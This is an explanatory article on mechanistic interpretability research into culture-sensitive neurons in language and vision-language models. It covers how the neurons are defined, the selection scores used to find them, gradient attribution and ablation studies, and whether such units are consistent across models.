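# Do culture-sensitive neurons and other internal units appear consistently across AI models?

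## What culture-sensitive units are, and what it means for models to share them

Culture-sensitive neurons are numerical units inside an AI model that respond more to material about one culture than to comparable material about others. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, define them by this relative response and note that they need not be dedicated to culture. Researchers look for these neurons in large language models, which generate text, and in vision-language models, which also take images. They usually rank a model's neurons by how selectively each one responds, switch off the top-ranked ones and see which questions the model then gets wrong. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behavior.

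If removing certain neurons from one model hurts its answers about Ethiopia, whether other models have those neurons too affects where much research effort should go. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) argues that detailed study of individual parts is worthwhile if the same parts recur across models. If they do not, researchers would do better to build automated tools that analyze each new model from scratch. Models can share neurons in several senses, some much easier to establish than others.

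### Neurons, attention heads and sparse features

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Every layer adds something to that vector. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, write the step as

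$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $f$ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Since layers only add, the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier layers have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; it is the channel through which layers pass results to one another.

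The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens available to it, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In the question "Which bread do people eat with stew in Ethiopia?" a head might carry information from "Ethiopia" to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can switch off one head without disabling the others.

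The MLP block works on one token at a time. Most recent models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020) tested in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted the variant called SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Without bias terms, it is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

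Here $x$ is the token's vector, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product inside the large brackets is the hidden layer, and each of its entries is a neuron. Neuron $n$ has a gate value $g_n$ (entry $n$ of the SiLU part), an up value $v_n$ (entry $n$ of $xW_{\text{up}}$) and one fixed vector, row $n$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. The neuron adds $g_n v_n$ times that vector to the residual stream. The decoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a mid-sized vision-language model, has about 530,000 such neurons, calculated from the counts that Zhao and colleagues give.

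A study that records only $g_n$ can miss large differences in what a neuron contributes. Zhao and colleagues record $g_n$ and count a neuron as firing when $g_n$ is positive. If the input to the gate is 2, $g_n$ is about 1.76. With an up value of 0.1, the neuron contributes 0.18 times its vector, but with an up value of −3 it contributes −5.3 times its vector, which is thirty times as much and in the opposite direction. Both cases count equally as firing. Ablation (switching the neuron off) avoids this problem because setting $g_n$ to zero removes the whole contribution whatever the up value was.

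Definitions also differ across studies and models. Yamamoto and colleagues count entries of the gate projection as neurons, along with entries of the query, key and value vectors that attention heads use to compute their weights and outputs. The gate function also varies. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), Qwen3's dense models use SwiGLU, while Gemma, Google's open-weight family, uses GeGLU, which replaces the $\sigma(z)$ in SiLU with the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi(z)$. Both functions keep the sign of their input, so a count of positive firings means the same thing in either family, but the sizes of the activations are not strictly comparable.

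Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to address this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes an activation vector $h$, turns it into a long list $z$ of mostly zeros, and rebuilds the original as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$. Each column of $D$ is a sparse feature, a direction in the model's activations that ideally stands for one concept. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few nonzero entries in $z$. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that success on these measures does not establish that the features match structure already in the model.

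Recent work has partly restored confidence in neurons as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reported that most neurons in one Qwen model have a single or clearly dominant computational role. It is therefore reasonable to study culture at the level of neurons, but a neuron with a clear role in one model could still lack a counterpart in another. Sparse features raise the same difficulty. Researchers learn them separately for each model, so two models' feature dictionaries have no built-in correspondence, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out.

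### Backbone and supervision

A vision-language model has a vision encoder that turns the image into a series of vectors, a connector (also called an alignment module) that converts those vectors into a form the language model can process, and a language decoder that processes image and text together and generates the answer. The decoder is an ordinary transformer. Developers usually start with an existing pretrained language model, the backbone, and train it further on image-text data and instructions. The data and objectives used in this later training are the supervision. Text-only models go through the same two stages, and their supervision is usually instruction tuning.

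Zhao and colleagues chose three models that differ in both respects. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B is built on a Mistral backbone. Pangea-7B, whose developers aimed at broad multilingual coverage, is built on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is built on that model's direct successor. The three models therefore come from only two lineages, and where Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL agree, their shared lineage may be the reason. The search covered only the decoder, so it would miss any culture-sensitive unit in the vision encoder or the connector.

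Backbone and supervision each cover several factors. According to Gurnee and colleagues, two models can differ in their random starting weights, size and architecture; in the amount, order and content of their data; and in their objective, optimizer and fine-tuning. Models from different developers usually differ in most of these at once. If their culture neurons also differ, you cannot tell from the comparison alone which factor was responsible.

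### Turning culture into a label

To compare a model's responses to different cultures, researchers need questions labeled by culture, which they get from benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). Yamamoto and colleagues used BLEnD, which covers everyday knowledge from 16 countries. Zhao and colleagues used CVQA, a set of questions about images that covers 39 pairs of a country and a language. Ethiopia, for example, counts as two cultures, Ethiopia-Amharic and Ethiopia-Oromo. Zhao and colleagues pooled India's six pairs into one group, Indonesia's four into another, and seven Spanish-speaking countries into a third, leaving 25 groups.

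A neuron that responds to Amharic text could be mistaken for one that responds to Ethiopian culture. To avoid this confusion, Zhao and colleagues asked every question in English translation, while Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, identified each language's neurons separately and subtracted them from the culture's set. Both methods narrow what "culture" means. The CVQA experimenters acknowledge that English questions about pictures test something closer to visual cultural knowledge than to culture as people live it through language.

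Critics find the labels too coarse. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 benchmarks and objects to those, including BLEnD, that treat a country as a culture, because national groups hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. Benchmarks that merge a language with a culture overlook diasporas, and several others take the majority's answer as correct and treat disagreement as noise. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) adds that such datasets mostly cover well-represented cultures and stay fixed while the cultures change. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) defends the labels as a partial view of culture, not a full representation of it.

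These criticisms matter less for comparisons between models, since every model is tested with the same labels. But the results apply only to those labels, so two models that share "Ethiopia neurons" may just share neurons for the few dozen dishes and landmarks that happen to be in the Ethiopian part of a benchmark.

### Units that respond and units that matter

A neuron can respond to Ethiopia without helping the model answer questions about it, most simply by responding to the country's name. Yamamoto and colleagues wrote a control dataset to identify such neurons. In one passage, a man applies for internships in two countries, only one company replies, and the model must say which country he went to. Answering requires attention to the country's name but no cultural knowledge, so they removed the neurons that contributed most to such answers from their list of culture neurons.

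What makes a neuron fire is also different from what it adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks incoherent if judged only by these unrelated inputs, even though its effect on the output is simple. Researchers who pick out culture neurons only by what makes them fire could be misled in the same way.

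Ablation is a more direct test of whether the model depends on a unit, but it also has weaknesses. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a model may have redundant pathways, so that removing a part it uses changes nothing. They also describe an earlier experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been inactive before the edit. A selective drop in accuracy is therefore decent evidence that the model depends on the units, at least under the conditions of the test, but finding no drop is poor evidence that it doesn't.

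### Five claims about consistency

When someone says that culture-sensitive units are consistent across models, the claim may be any of these, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Every model has such units.
2. Removing a culture's units has the same selective effect in every model: it hurts answers about that culture and largely spares the others.
3. The units sit at a similar relative depth, meaning the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.
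4. Single units correspond one to one, so that a particular neuron in one model has an identifiable counterpart in another.
5. Those units play the same part in the same computation.

Claim 1 can hold while claim 2 fails, as in this hypothetical pair of models. Model A has 28 layers and a group of neurons in layer 7 that respond selectively to Ethiopia. Model B has 32 layers and a similar group in layer 24. Switching off A's group lowers its accuracy on Ethiopian questions by six percentage points and barely affects its other answers. Switching off B's group doesn't lower its accuracy, because a second set of neurons supplies the same knowledge.

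If B had no backup, it would lose six points as well. The effects would then match, but claim 3 would fail because A's group is at a relative depth of 0.25 and B's is at 0.75. If B's group were at layer 8 instead, the depths would match too. But A might have one neuron for Ethiopian food and another for Ethiopian places, while B has a dozen that each respond to a mixture of the two. Claim 4 would then fail because no single neuron in B would correspond to A's food neuron.

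Finally, claim 5 can be false even if every neuron in A's group has a counterpart in B that fires on exactly the same inputs. When the question is about bread, A's neuron might raise the probability of the answer "injera", while its counterpart in B lowers the probability of "naan" and other wrong answers, and "injera" itself comes from somewhere else in B's network. Switching off either neuron can make its model lose the answer "injera". Only tracing what each neuron adds and where that goes would show that the two do different jobs.

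The claims are ordered by how much they demand, but a more demanding claim does not always imply the less demanding ones. Neurons could match one to one but sit at different depths, and two models could run the same computation with three neurons in one and ten in the other. "The same computation" is also hard to define, even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports variants of a single task where the circuit (the set of connected parts that performs the task) found on each variant did not explain the model's behavior on the other. Likewise, a circuit found on questions about Ethiopian food might well fail to explain the model's answers about Ethiopian holidays.

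### Levels of universality and axes of correspondence

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels at which networks can be alike. Functional universality means that they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Algorithmic universality means that they do so by the same steps. For example, two transformers that both sort strings correctly may use different sorting methods. Representational universality means that their internal vectors contain the same information, and implementation universality means that individual components, such as single neurons, specialize in the same computation. Similarity at each level is a matter of degree, so two components can be formally identical or only loosely similar.

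In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes of correspondence that could justify applying a finding from one model to another. Components can do the same thing (functional), emerge at the same point in training (developmental), sit at the same absolute or relative depth (positional), interact with other components in the same way (relational), or occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations (configurational). Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum standard and probably the only necessary one, with agreement on the other axes adding confidence.

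| Claim | Evidence it needs | Nearest level of universality | Nearest axis of correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model has such units | A selective response in each model | Implementation, loosely | Functional, in part |
| Removal has the same selective effect | The same ablation test in each model | Functional | Functional |
| Similar relative depth | Counts of units by layer | None | Positional |
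| One-to-one correspondence | Matching of single units on shared inputs | Implementation | None; configurational agreement would support it |
| Same part in the same computation | Tracing of what feeds each unit and what its output affects | Algorithmic and implementation | Relational |

The first row reads "in part" because a selective response does not yet establish a function. Trott has the same reservation about his experiment on attention heads that attend to the previous token. He followed these heads through training in four sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models, with nine random starts for each size. The heads emerged at nearly the same time in all of the models, after roughly two billion tokens of text. Their position varied more. In the smallest size, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random start, though across sizes there was some sign of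 a peak in the middle layers. These models shared their training data, and the heads do something very simple, so there is less reason to expect culture neurons in models from different developers to appear in the same layers.

None of the five claims corresponds to the developmental axis, on which the heads in Trott's study were most consistent. To test culture neurons on this axis, researchers would need copies of each model saved at many stages of pretraining, which are not available for most models.

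## How culture-sensitive neurons are selected

To compare the culture neurons of two models, researchers must first pick them out of several hundred thousand neurons in each model. They use a selector, a rule that scores every neuron for a given culture, and keep the neurons with the best scores. Most of the selectors used for culture come from earlier work on languages, and they can give completely different results even when scoring only three neurons.

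### Scores based on how often a neuron fires

Four of the selectors that Zhao and colleagues compare start from the same measurement, the firing probability of neuron $n$ for culture $c$:

$$P_n^{(c)} = \frac{K_n^{(c)}}{T_c}$$

Here $T_c$ is the number of tokens in the questions about culture $c$, and $K_n^{(c)}$ is the number of those tokens on which the neuron's gate value is positive. The count includes text and image tokens but excludes padding and special markers.

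Activation probability (LAP) uses this number as the score, so $s_n^{\text{LAP}}(c) = P_n^{(c)}$. It gives high scores to neurons that fire often for a culture, even if they fire just as often for every other culture. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, accepted a neuron if it fired on more than 95% of a language's tokens, while Zhao and colleagues took the top 1% of the ranking.

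Tang and colleagues proposed activation probability entropy (LAPE) as a better score. It divides a neuron's firing probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and takes the entropy of the result:

$$\tilde P_n^{(c)} = \frac{P_n^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'} P_n^{(c')}}, \qquad s_n^{\text{LAPE}} = -\sum_{c} \tilde P_n^{(c)} \log \tilde P_n^{(c)}$$

Entropy is low when a neuron fires mostly for a few cultures and highest when it fires equally for all of them, so the neurons with the lowest scores are the best candidates for culture-sensitive neurons. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke apply the same formula to texts grouped by culture and call the measure CAPE.

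The entropy is a single number per neuron and does not show which culture the neuron favors. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assign each one to every language for which its firing probability exceeds a cutoff, the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities in the model. A neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons that Tang and colleagues found were the same. Zhao and colleagues apply the cutoff first, use entropy only to select a pool of low-entropy neurons from those left, and then rank the pool by firing probability for the culture in question, which is the LAP order.

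Mean activation difference (MAD) measures how far a neuron's firing probability for one culture lies from its average over all cultures, $\bar P_n$:

$$s_n^{\text{MAD}}(c) = \left| P_n^{(c)} - \bar P_n \right|$$

Because the MAD score uses an absolute value, a neuron that is unusually inactive for a culture can score as well as one that is unusually active. For example, if a neuron's firing probability is 0.10 for culture 1 and 0.50 for each of three others, its MAD score for culture 1 is 0.30, even though it responds least to that culture. Some researchers include such neurons on purpose. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes an earlier method for selecting language neurons, which keeps the thousand most positively associated with a language and the thousand most negatively associated. The paper objects that this method doesn't settle how many neurons to take from each end.

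Zhao and colleagues introduced contrastive activation margin (ConAct), which compares a neuron's top culture with the runner-up:

$$s_n^{\text{ConAct}}(c) = \begin{cases} P_n^{(1)} - P_n^{(2)} & \text{if } c \text{ is the neuron's top culture} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$P_n^{(1)}$ and $P_n^{(2)}$ are the neuron's highest and second-highest firing probabilities. Each neuron can belong to only one culture, and it scores well only if $P_n^{(1)}$ is clearly higher than $P_n^{(2)}$.

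### Three neurons ranked four ways

Suppose a benchmark covers four cultures and a model has three neurons, A, B and C. We want to find the best neuron for culture 1.

| Neuron | Firing probabilities, cultures 1 to 4 | LAP | MAD | ConAct | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.30 | 1.154 |
| B | 0.30, 0.28, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.145 | 0.02 | 0.932 |
| C | 0.90, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.0375 | 0.05 | 1.386 |
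| Ranking, best first | | C, A, B | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C |

The LAP score is the first entry in each list. The MAD scores in the table are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.90 minus the averages 0.175, 0.155 and 0.8625, respectively. The ConAct scores are 0.40 − 0.10, 0.30 − 0.28 and 0.90 − 0.85.

Entropy takes a little more work. A's probabilities add up to 0.70, so its normalized values are 0.571 and three times 0.143. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

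$$-(0.571 \ln 0.571 + 3 \times 0.143 \ln 0.143) \approx 0.320 + 0.834 = 1.154$$

B's probabilities add up to 0.62. Dividing each by this sum gives 0.484, 0.452, 0.032 and 0.032, so the entropy is 0.351 + 0.359 + 0.111 + 0.111 ≈ 0.932. C's normalized values are 0.261, 0.246, 0.246 and 0.246. Their entropy is 1.386, almost exactly the maximum for four cultures, $\ln 4$.

C fires nearly all the time, which is enough to rank it first under LAP. B has the lowest entropy because it fires almost only for cultures 1 and 2, but it ranks last under ConAct because it barely distinguishes between those two. Most people would pick A, and two of the four scores rank it first.

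LAPE's cutoff can change the outcome again. In LLaMA-2 70B, the 95th percentile was 0.515. A similar cutoff would exclude A and B, leaving only C, the least selective of the three.

The scores also depend on how the researcher divides up the cultures. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) makes this point about LAPE and the choice of languages, and it applies equally to MAD and ConAct. If cultures 1 and 2 are neighbors and the researcher merges them into one group, with equal numbers of tokens from each, B's probabilities become 0.29, 0.02 and 0.02. Its ConAct score rises from 0.02 to 0.27, while A's falls from 0.30 to 0.15, so B scores highest for the merged group. Zhao and colleagues count Ethiopia as two cultures, so neurons that respond to Ethiopia in general have small margins. Under the same grouping, neurons that respond to the Spanish-speaking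 world in general can have large ones.

### Why the top 1% is never empty

Zhao and colleagues select the top 1% of neurons for each culture, however low the scores are. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that is about 5,300 neurons per culture. Even if no neuron in a model had any real preference for a culture, the rule would still return 5,300 "Ethiopia neurons". Each culture has its own finite set of questions, so the measured firing probabilities would differ a little by chance, and some neurons would rank highest. ConAct assigns each neuron to one culture, so its 25 lists do not overlap. If all of them fill up, the method labels a quarter of the decoder's neurons as culture-sensitive.

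The selection rule guarantees that some neurons in every model will be labeled culture-sensitive, so finding them is not by itself evidence that every model has culture-sensitive neurons. That is the weakest of the five claims about consistency.

Other parts of interpretability have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar result from a language model with random weights. When the model processed 300 film-review sentences, some of its internal components correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove this result but leave other false findings in place. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with randomized weights and checking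 whether the trained network does better.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) makes such a comparison using a fixed score threshold instead of a fixed percentage. It counts neurons with a specialization score of at least 0.9, then repeats the count in networks with randomly oriented weights, where at most 0.000025% of active neurons pass. Because a fixed threshold can select almost no neurons, a large count is informative.

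Another option is to shuffle the labels, as *ConceptTracer* (2026) does to test whether a neuron is linked to a concept. It randomly reassigns the concept labels among the inputs many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a score at least as high as the real one. For culture, a researcher would shuffle the culture labels among the questions and recompute every ConAct margin. If the top 1% of neurons started at a margin of 0.05 with the real labels and 0.045 with shuffled ones, much of the list could be noise.

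Zhao and colleagues use a random baseline for a different purpose. They switch off a random 1% of neurons to test whether removing any 1% does damage. This checks the ablation, which provides their evidence that culture-sensitive neurons are real.

### One rule, different models

A fixed rule can also pick out different kinds of neurons in different models. Zhao and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a neuron's firing probability across cultures exceeded the mean for 12.27% of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 9.57% in Pangea-7B, but only 0.03% in LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. They interpreted this as high variability in the first two models and designed ConAct to be less sensitive to it.

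There is another explanation, because a standard deviation can exceed the mean either when the spread is wide or when the mean is tiny. The average standard deviation was lowest in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.015) and highest in LLaVA (0.020). This suggests that the two models with a Qwen backbone have many neurons that almost never fire on these questions, and that LLaVA has hardly any.

A fourth neuron, D, with firing probabilities of 0.02, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, would have an entropy of 0.531, the lowest in the example, but would rank last under LAP, MAD and ConAct. If a model has tens of thousands of neurons like D, they will fill the list of lowest-entropy neurons unless a cutoff removes them. In a model without such neurons, those places go to neurons like B.

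*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* aimed to select 1% of neurons in each of four text models. It selected 4,588 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7,373 in Gemma-3-12B, both about 1%, but only 1,004 in Qwen2.5-7B, about 0.2%. The paper attributes small deviations from the target to neurons that belong to several cultures, but such overlap seems unlikely to explain a fivefold shortfall. An activity cutoff would explain it better if most of the low-entropy neurons in Qwen2.5-7B rarely fire.

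The cutoffs vary from model to model. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, call LAPE highly dependent on its thresholds. The 95th percentile of firing probabilities was 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a neuron that fires on 54% of tokens for its top language would pass the cutoff in CodeLlama but not in Llama. They also found that the usual settings select different numbers of neurons for different languages, and instead selected the same number, about 400, for each.

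A percentile cutoff adjusts to each model and yields comparable numbers of neurons, but those in one model may be far more selective than those in the other. Using an absolute cutoff makes the neurons comparably selective, though there may be thousands in one model and almost none in the other. Reporting both helps in assessing consistency, since a large difference in the number of strongly selective neurons would itself be a difference between the models.

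### What firing counts leave out

Yamamoto and colleagues object to all selectors of this kind on two grounds. One is that culture, unlike language, is not present in every token. Every token of an Amharic text is Amharic, but only a few words of an English question about Ethiopian food may relate to Ethiopia, and the instructions and much of the wording are the same for all countries. If a neuron fires only on the two tokens of "injera" in a 400-token prompt, its firing probability for that prompt is 0.005. Neuron C, which fires on almost everything, has a ConAct margin ten times as large.

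They also object that firing counts ignore negative activations. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so negative gate values are small but not zero. With a gate value of −0.25 and an up value of 4, a neuron still adds −1 times its output vector to the residual stream. Selectors that count only positive values treat that neuron as inactive.

Research on languages shows that this omission can be serious. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that gate values are positive only about 25% of the time. The paper compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations in two languages, $p^k$ and $p^{k'}$, by the area they share:

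$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p^{k}(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\big)\, dv$$

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are fully separate. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups with as little overlap as possible, then selects the neuron if even the most similar pair of languages from different groups overlaps very little. Of the neurons it found for English, 63–72% had a negative average activation on English text. When the researchers changed the values of these negative-average neurons to make a model switch from English to another language, the output was in the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the English neurons with positive averages and 1% for those that LAPE selected.

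*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also tested selection on the product of gate and up value, which determines what the neuron contributes. That product is positive about half the time in every language, so firing probabilities are all near 0.5 and their entropy is almost uninformative. LAPE and a later variant lost 74–90% of their selectivity (the damage that changing the neurons does to the target language, relative to other languages). The paper's new method lost about a third. Whether culture neurons are negative as often as language neurons remains to be tested, and a selector that counts only positive firing could not be used to test it.

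### Gradient attribution

Yamamoto and colleagues score neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Let $P(y|x)$ be the probability that a model gives to the correct answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $n$ be the neuron's value at one token. The score at that token is

$$s = n \times \frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial n}$$

This is an estimate of how much the probability would fall if the neuron were zero. To derive it, write $P(u)$ for the probability when the neuron has the value $u$ and everything before it in the network stays the same. A first-order Taylor expansion around the actual value $n$ gives

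$$P(u) \approx P(n) + P'(n)(u - n)$$

Setting $u = 0$ and rearranging gives $P(n) - P(0) \approx n P'(n)$, which is the score. This also works for negative values, because a negative $n$ with a negative slope gives a positive score.

Yamamoto and colleagues use an estimate because measuring each neuron's effect directly would take too much computation. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.1 million neurons by their broader definition, and they used 12,701 questions to find culture neurons. Zeroing each neuron separately for each question would take about 14 billion runs of the model. The gradient gives the scores of all neurons on a question at once, and the whole calculation took at most four hours per model.

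They then take the highest score over all tokens, because they think only some tokens carry cultural content. They add up these scores across questions, weighting each by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Switching off the neurons selected this way lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on held-out cultural questions from 64% to 38%. When they used the average over tokens to select about as many neurons, switching those off lowered accuracy only to 60%.

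The method's main limit is that it is local and linear. It takes the slope at the neuron's current value and assumes that the slope stays the same down to zero. Suppose that the probability of the right answer depends on a neuron as $P(u) = \sigma(3u - 2)$ and that the neuron's value is 2. The probability is then 0.98 and would fall to 0.12 without the neuron, a drop of 0.86. But the score is only 0.11, because the neuron has pushed the probability close to 1, where the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.053.

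The next term of the expansion shows where the error comes from:

$$P(n) - P(0) = nP'(n) - \tfrac{1}{2}n^2P''(n) + \dots$$

The score omits every term after $nP'(n)$, including a quadratic term that grows with the square of the neuron's value. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) studies the same approximation in attribution patching, where the researcher replaces an activation with one from another prompt instead of setting it to zero. It finds that the quadratic term accounts for most of the error and proposes a correction that computes this term.

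Comparisons of estimated and measured effects give reason for caution about gradient-based estimates. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak relationship between the two for connections between model components ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. *AtP* (2024) found that the estimate missed many important components, especially among the queries and keys of attention heads. When one token already gets nearly all of a head's attention, small changes to queries or keys barely affect the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Yamamoto and colleagues score queries and keys too, so their method may undercount culture neurons in attention blocks.

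### Filters against false positives

A neuron can score high for reasons other than culture, and researchers have tried several ways to rule these out. Zhao and colleagues record activations only on questions that the model answers correctly, to exclude noise from failed attempts. When models differ in accuracy, this filter selects their neurons using partly different questions. Of the 101 Japanese questions in the selection set, Pangea-7B answered 22 correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 39. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would produce about 25 correct answers, and Pangea's "Japan neurons" may therefore come largely from lucky guesses. Using only questions that every model answers correctly would make the questions the same for all models but leave even smaller samples.

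Yamamoto and colleagues control for the format of the task by making a copy of each question that keeps the instructions and answer options but leaves out the question itself. For a question about common snacks for preschool children in the UK, the copy still lists cookie, egg, fruit and jelly. They subtract a neuron's score on the copies from its score on the full questions to exclude neurons that help the model handle multiple-choice tests. Without this step, they selected fewer neurons in Gemma-3-12B (6,494 instead of 8,087), but switching them off did more harm to general abilities. Accuracy on a test of common sense fell to 70%, compared with 75% when the neurons selected with the control were switched off. The subtraction may also remove some culture-sensitive neurons, because answer options can be cultural too. If the options are injera, naan, tortilla and pita, a neuron that recognizes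 injera may respond to the copy as well as the full question.

To remove neurons that react only to a country's name, they discard the top 1% of neurons on CountryRC, their control dataset of passages like the one about internships. The effect of this filter depends on the model. When they skipped it and switched off the selected neurons, accuracy on held-out CountryRC questions stayed at 100% in Qwen3-14B but fell from 100% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 0.13% in phi-4, a model from Microsoft. With the filter, accuracy was at least 96% in all six models. Without it, they would have compared culture neurons in one model with neurons for reading country names in another. Since random guessing gives 25%, the scores near zero also suggest that switching off the unfiltered neurons broke something more basic, perhaps the ability to answer in the required format.

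For neurons tied to a single country, Yamamoto and colleagues add a test of specificity. They compute

$$z^{(c)} = \frac{s^{(c)} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $s^{(c)}$ is the neuron's score for country $c$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores over 16 countries. They remove the neuron from the country's list if $z^{(c)}$ is below 0.5. This is a lenient threshold. A neuron that contributes equally to twelve countries and not at all to the other four has a $z$ of about 0.58 for each of the twelve, so it could pass as specific to all of them.

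Language is the hardest confound to remove when the texts for each culture are in that culture's own language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* subtracts the language's neurons, $\mathbb{L}_k$, which it finds with Wikipedia text, from the culture's, $\mathbb{C}_m$:

$$\mathbb{P}_m = \mathbb{C}_m \setminus \mathbb{L}_k$$

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remain after the language neurons are subtracted. But both sets are selected with a 1% cutoff, so a neuron that responds mainly to Persian but just misses the cutoff for language neurons stays in the Persian culture set as a "pure" culture neuron. A neuron would also stay if it responds to features of Persian that are common in the cultural texts but rare on Wikipedia, such as slang or poetic language.

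## Switching off culture-sensitive neurons in three vision-language models

Zhao and colleagues tested whether models depend on the candidate neurons a selector identifies by switching them off in three vision-language models of similar size: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. They wanted to know whether culture-sensitive neurons emerge across different architectures and kinds of training. In Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea, switching off a culture's neurons clearly hurt answers about that culture more than answers about others. In LLaVA, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Because Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea have closely related backbones, the experiment is good evidence of consistency within one lineage but not across lineages.

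### The CVQA questions

The questions come from *CVQA*, a benchmark by Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) with 10,374 multiple-choice questions about 5,239 images. Fluent speakers who knew the local culture chose images from ten categories, including food, sports and landmarks. They wrote up to three questions per image, each with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones, and a second annotator checked every entry. One image shows tilgul, an Indian sweet of sesame seeds and jaggery, and the model must pick the festival where people typically eat it.

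Other questions have little to do with culture. One example from Romero and colleagues is about the color of the T-shirt worn by the youngest person in a group. They also didn't balance the categories within each country-language pair, and they found that the mix of question types varies. The Bengali questions from India, for instance, include many "how" questions. If many of those are about how many objects are in the picture, a neuron that helps with counting could be mistaken for an "India neuron". Testing it on new questions from the same benchmark wouldn't reveal the mistake, which could recur in every model.

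### How the ablation works

Zhao and colleagues used 5,178 questions, all in English, to identify neurons and kept the other 5,196 for evaluation. Most images have two questions, so some images appeared in both halves unless the split kept each pair together. Neurons that respond to a particular picture could then look like culture-sensitive neurons.

For each culture, the researchers made a mask from the 1% of decoder neurons that a selector ranked highest. While a model answered the evaluation questions, they set the gate value of every neuron in the mask to zero at both image and text tokens. The model had to write out the full text of its chosen option, not just its letter. If it mentioned several options, the scoring program counted the last one.

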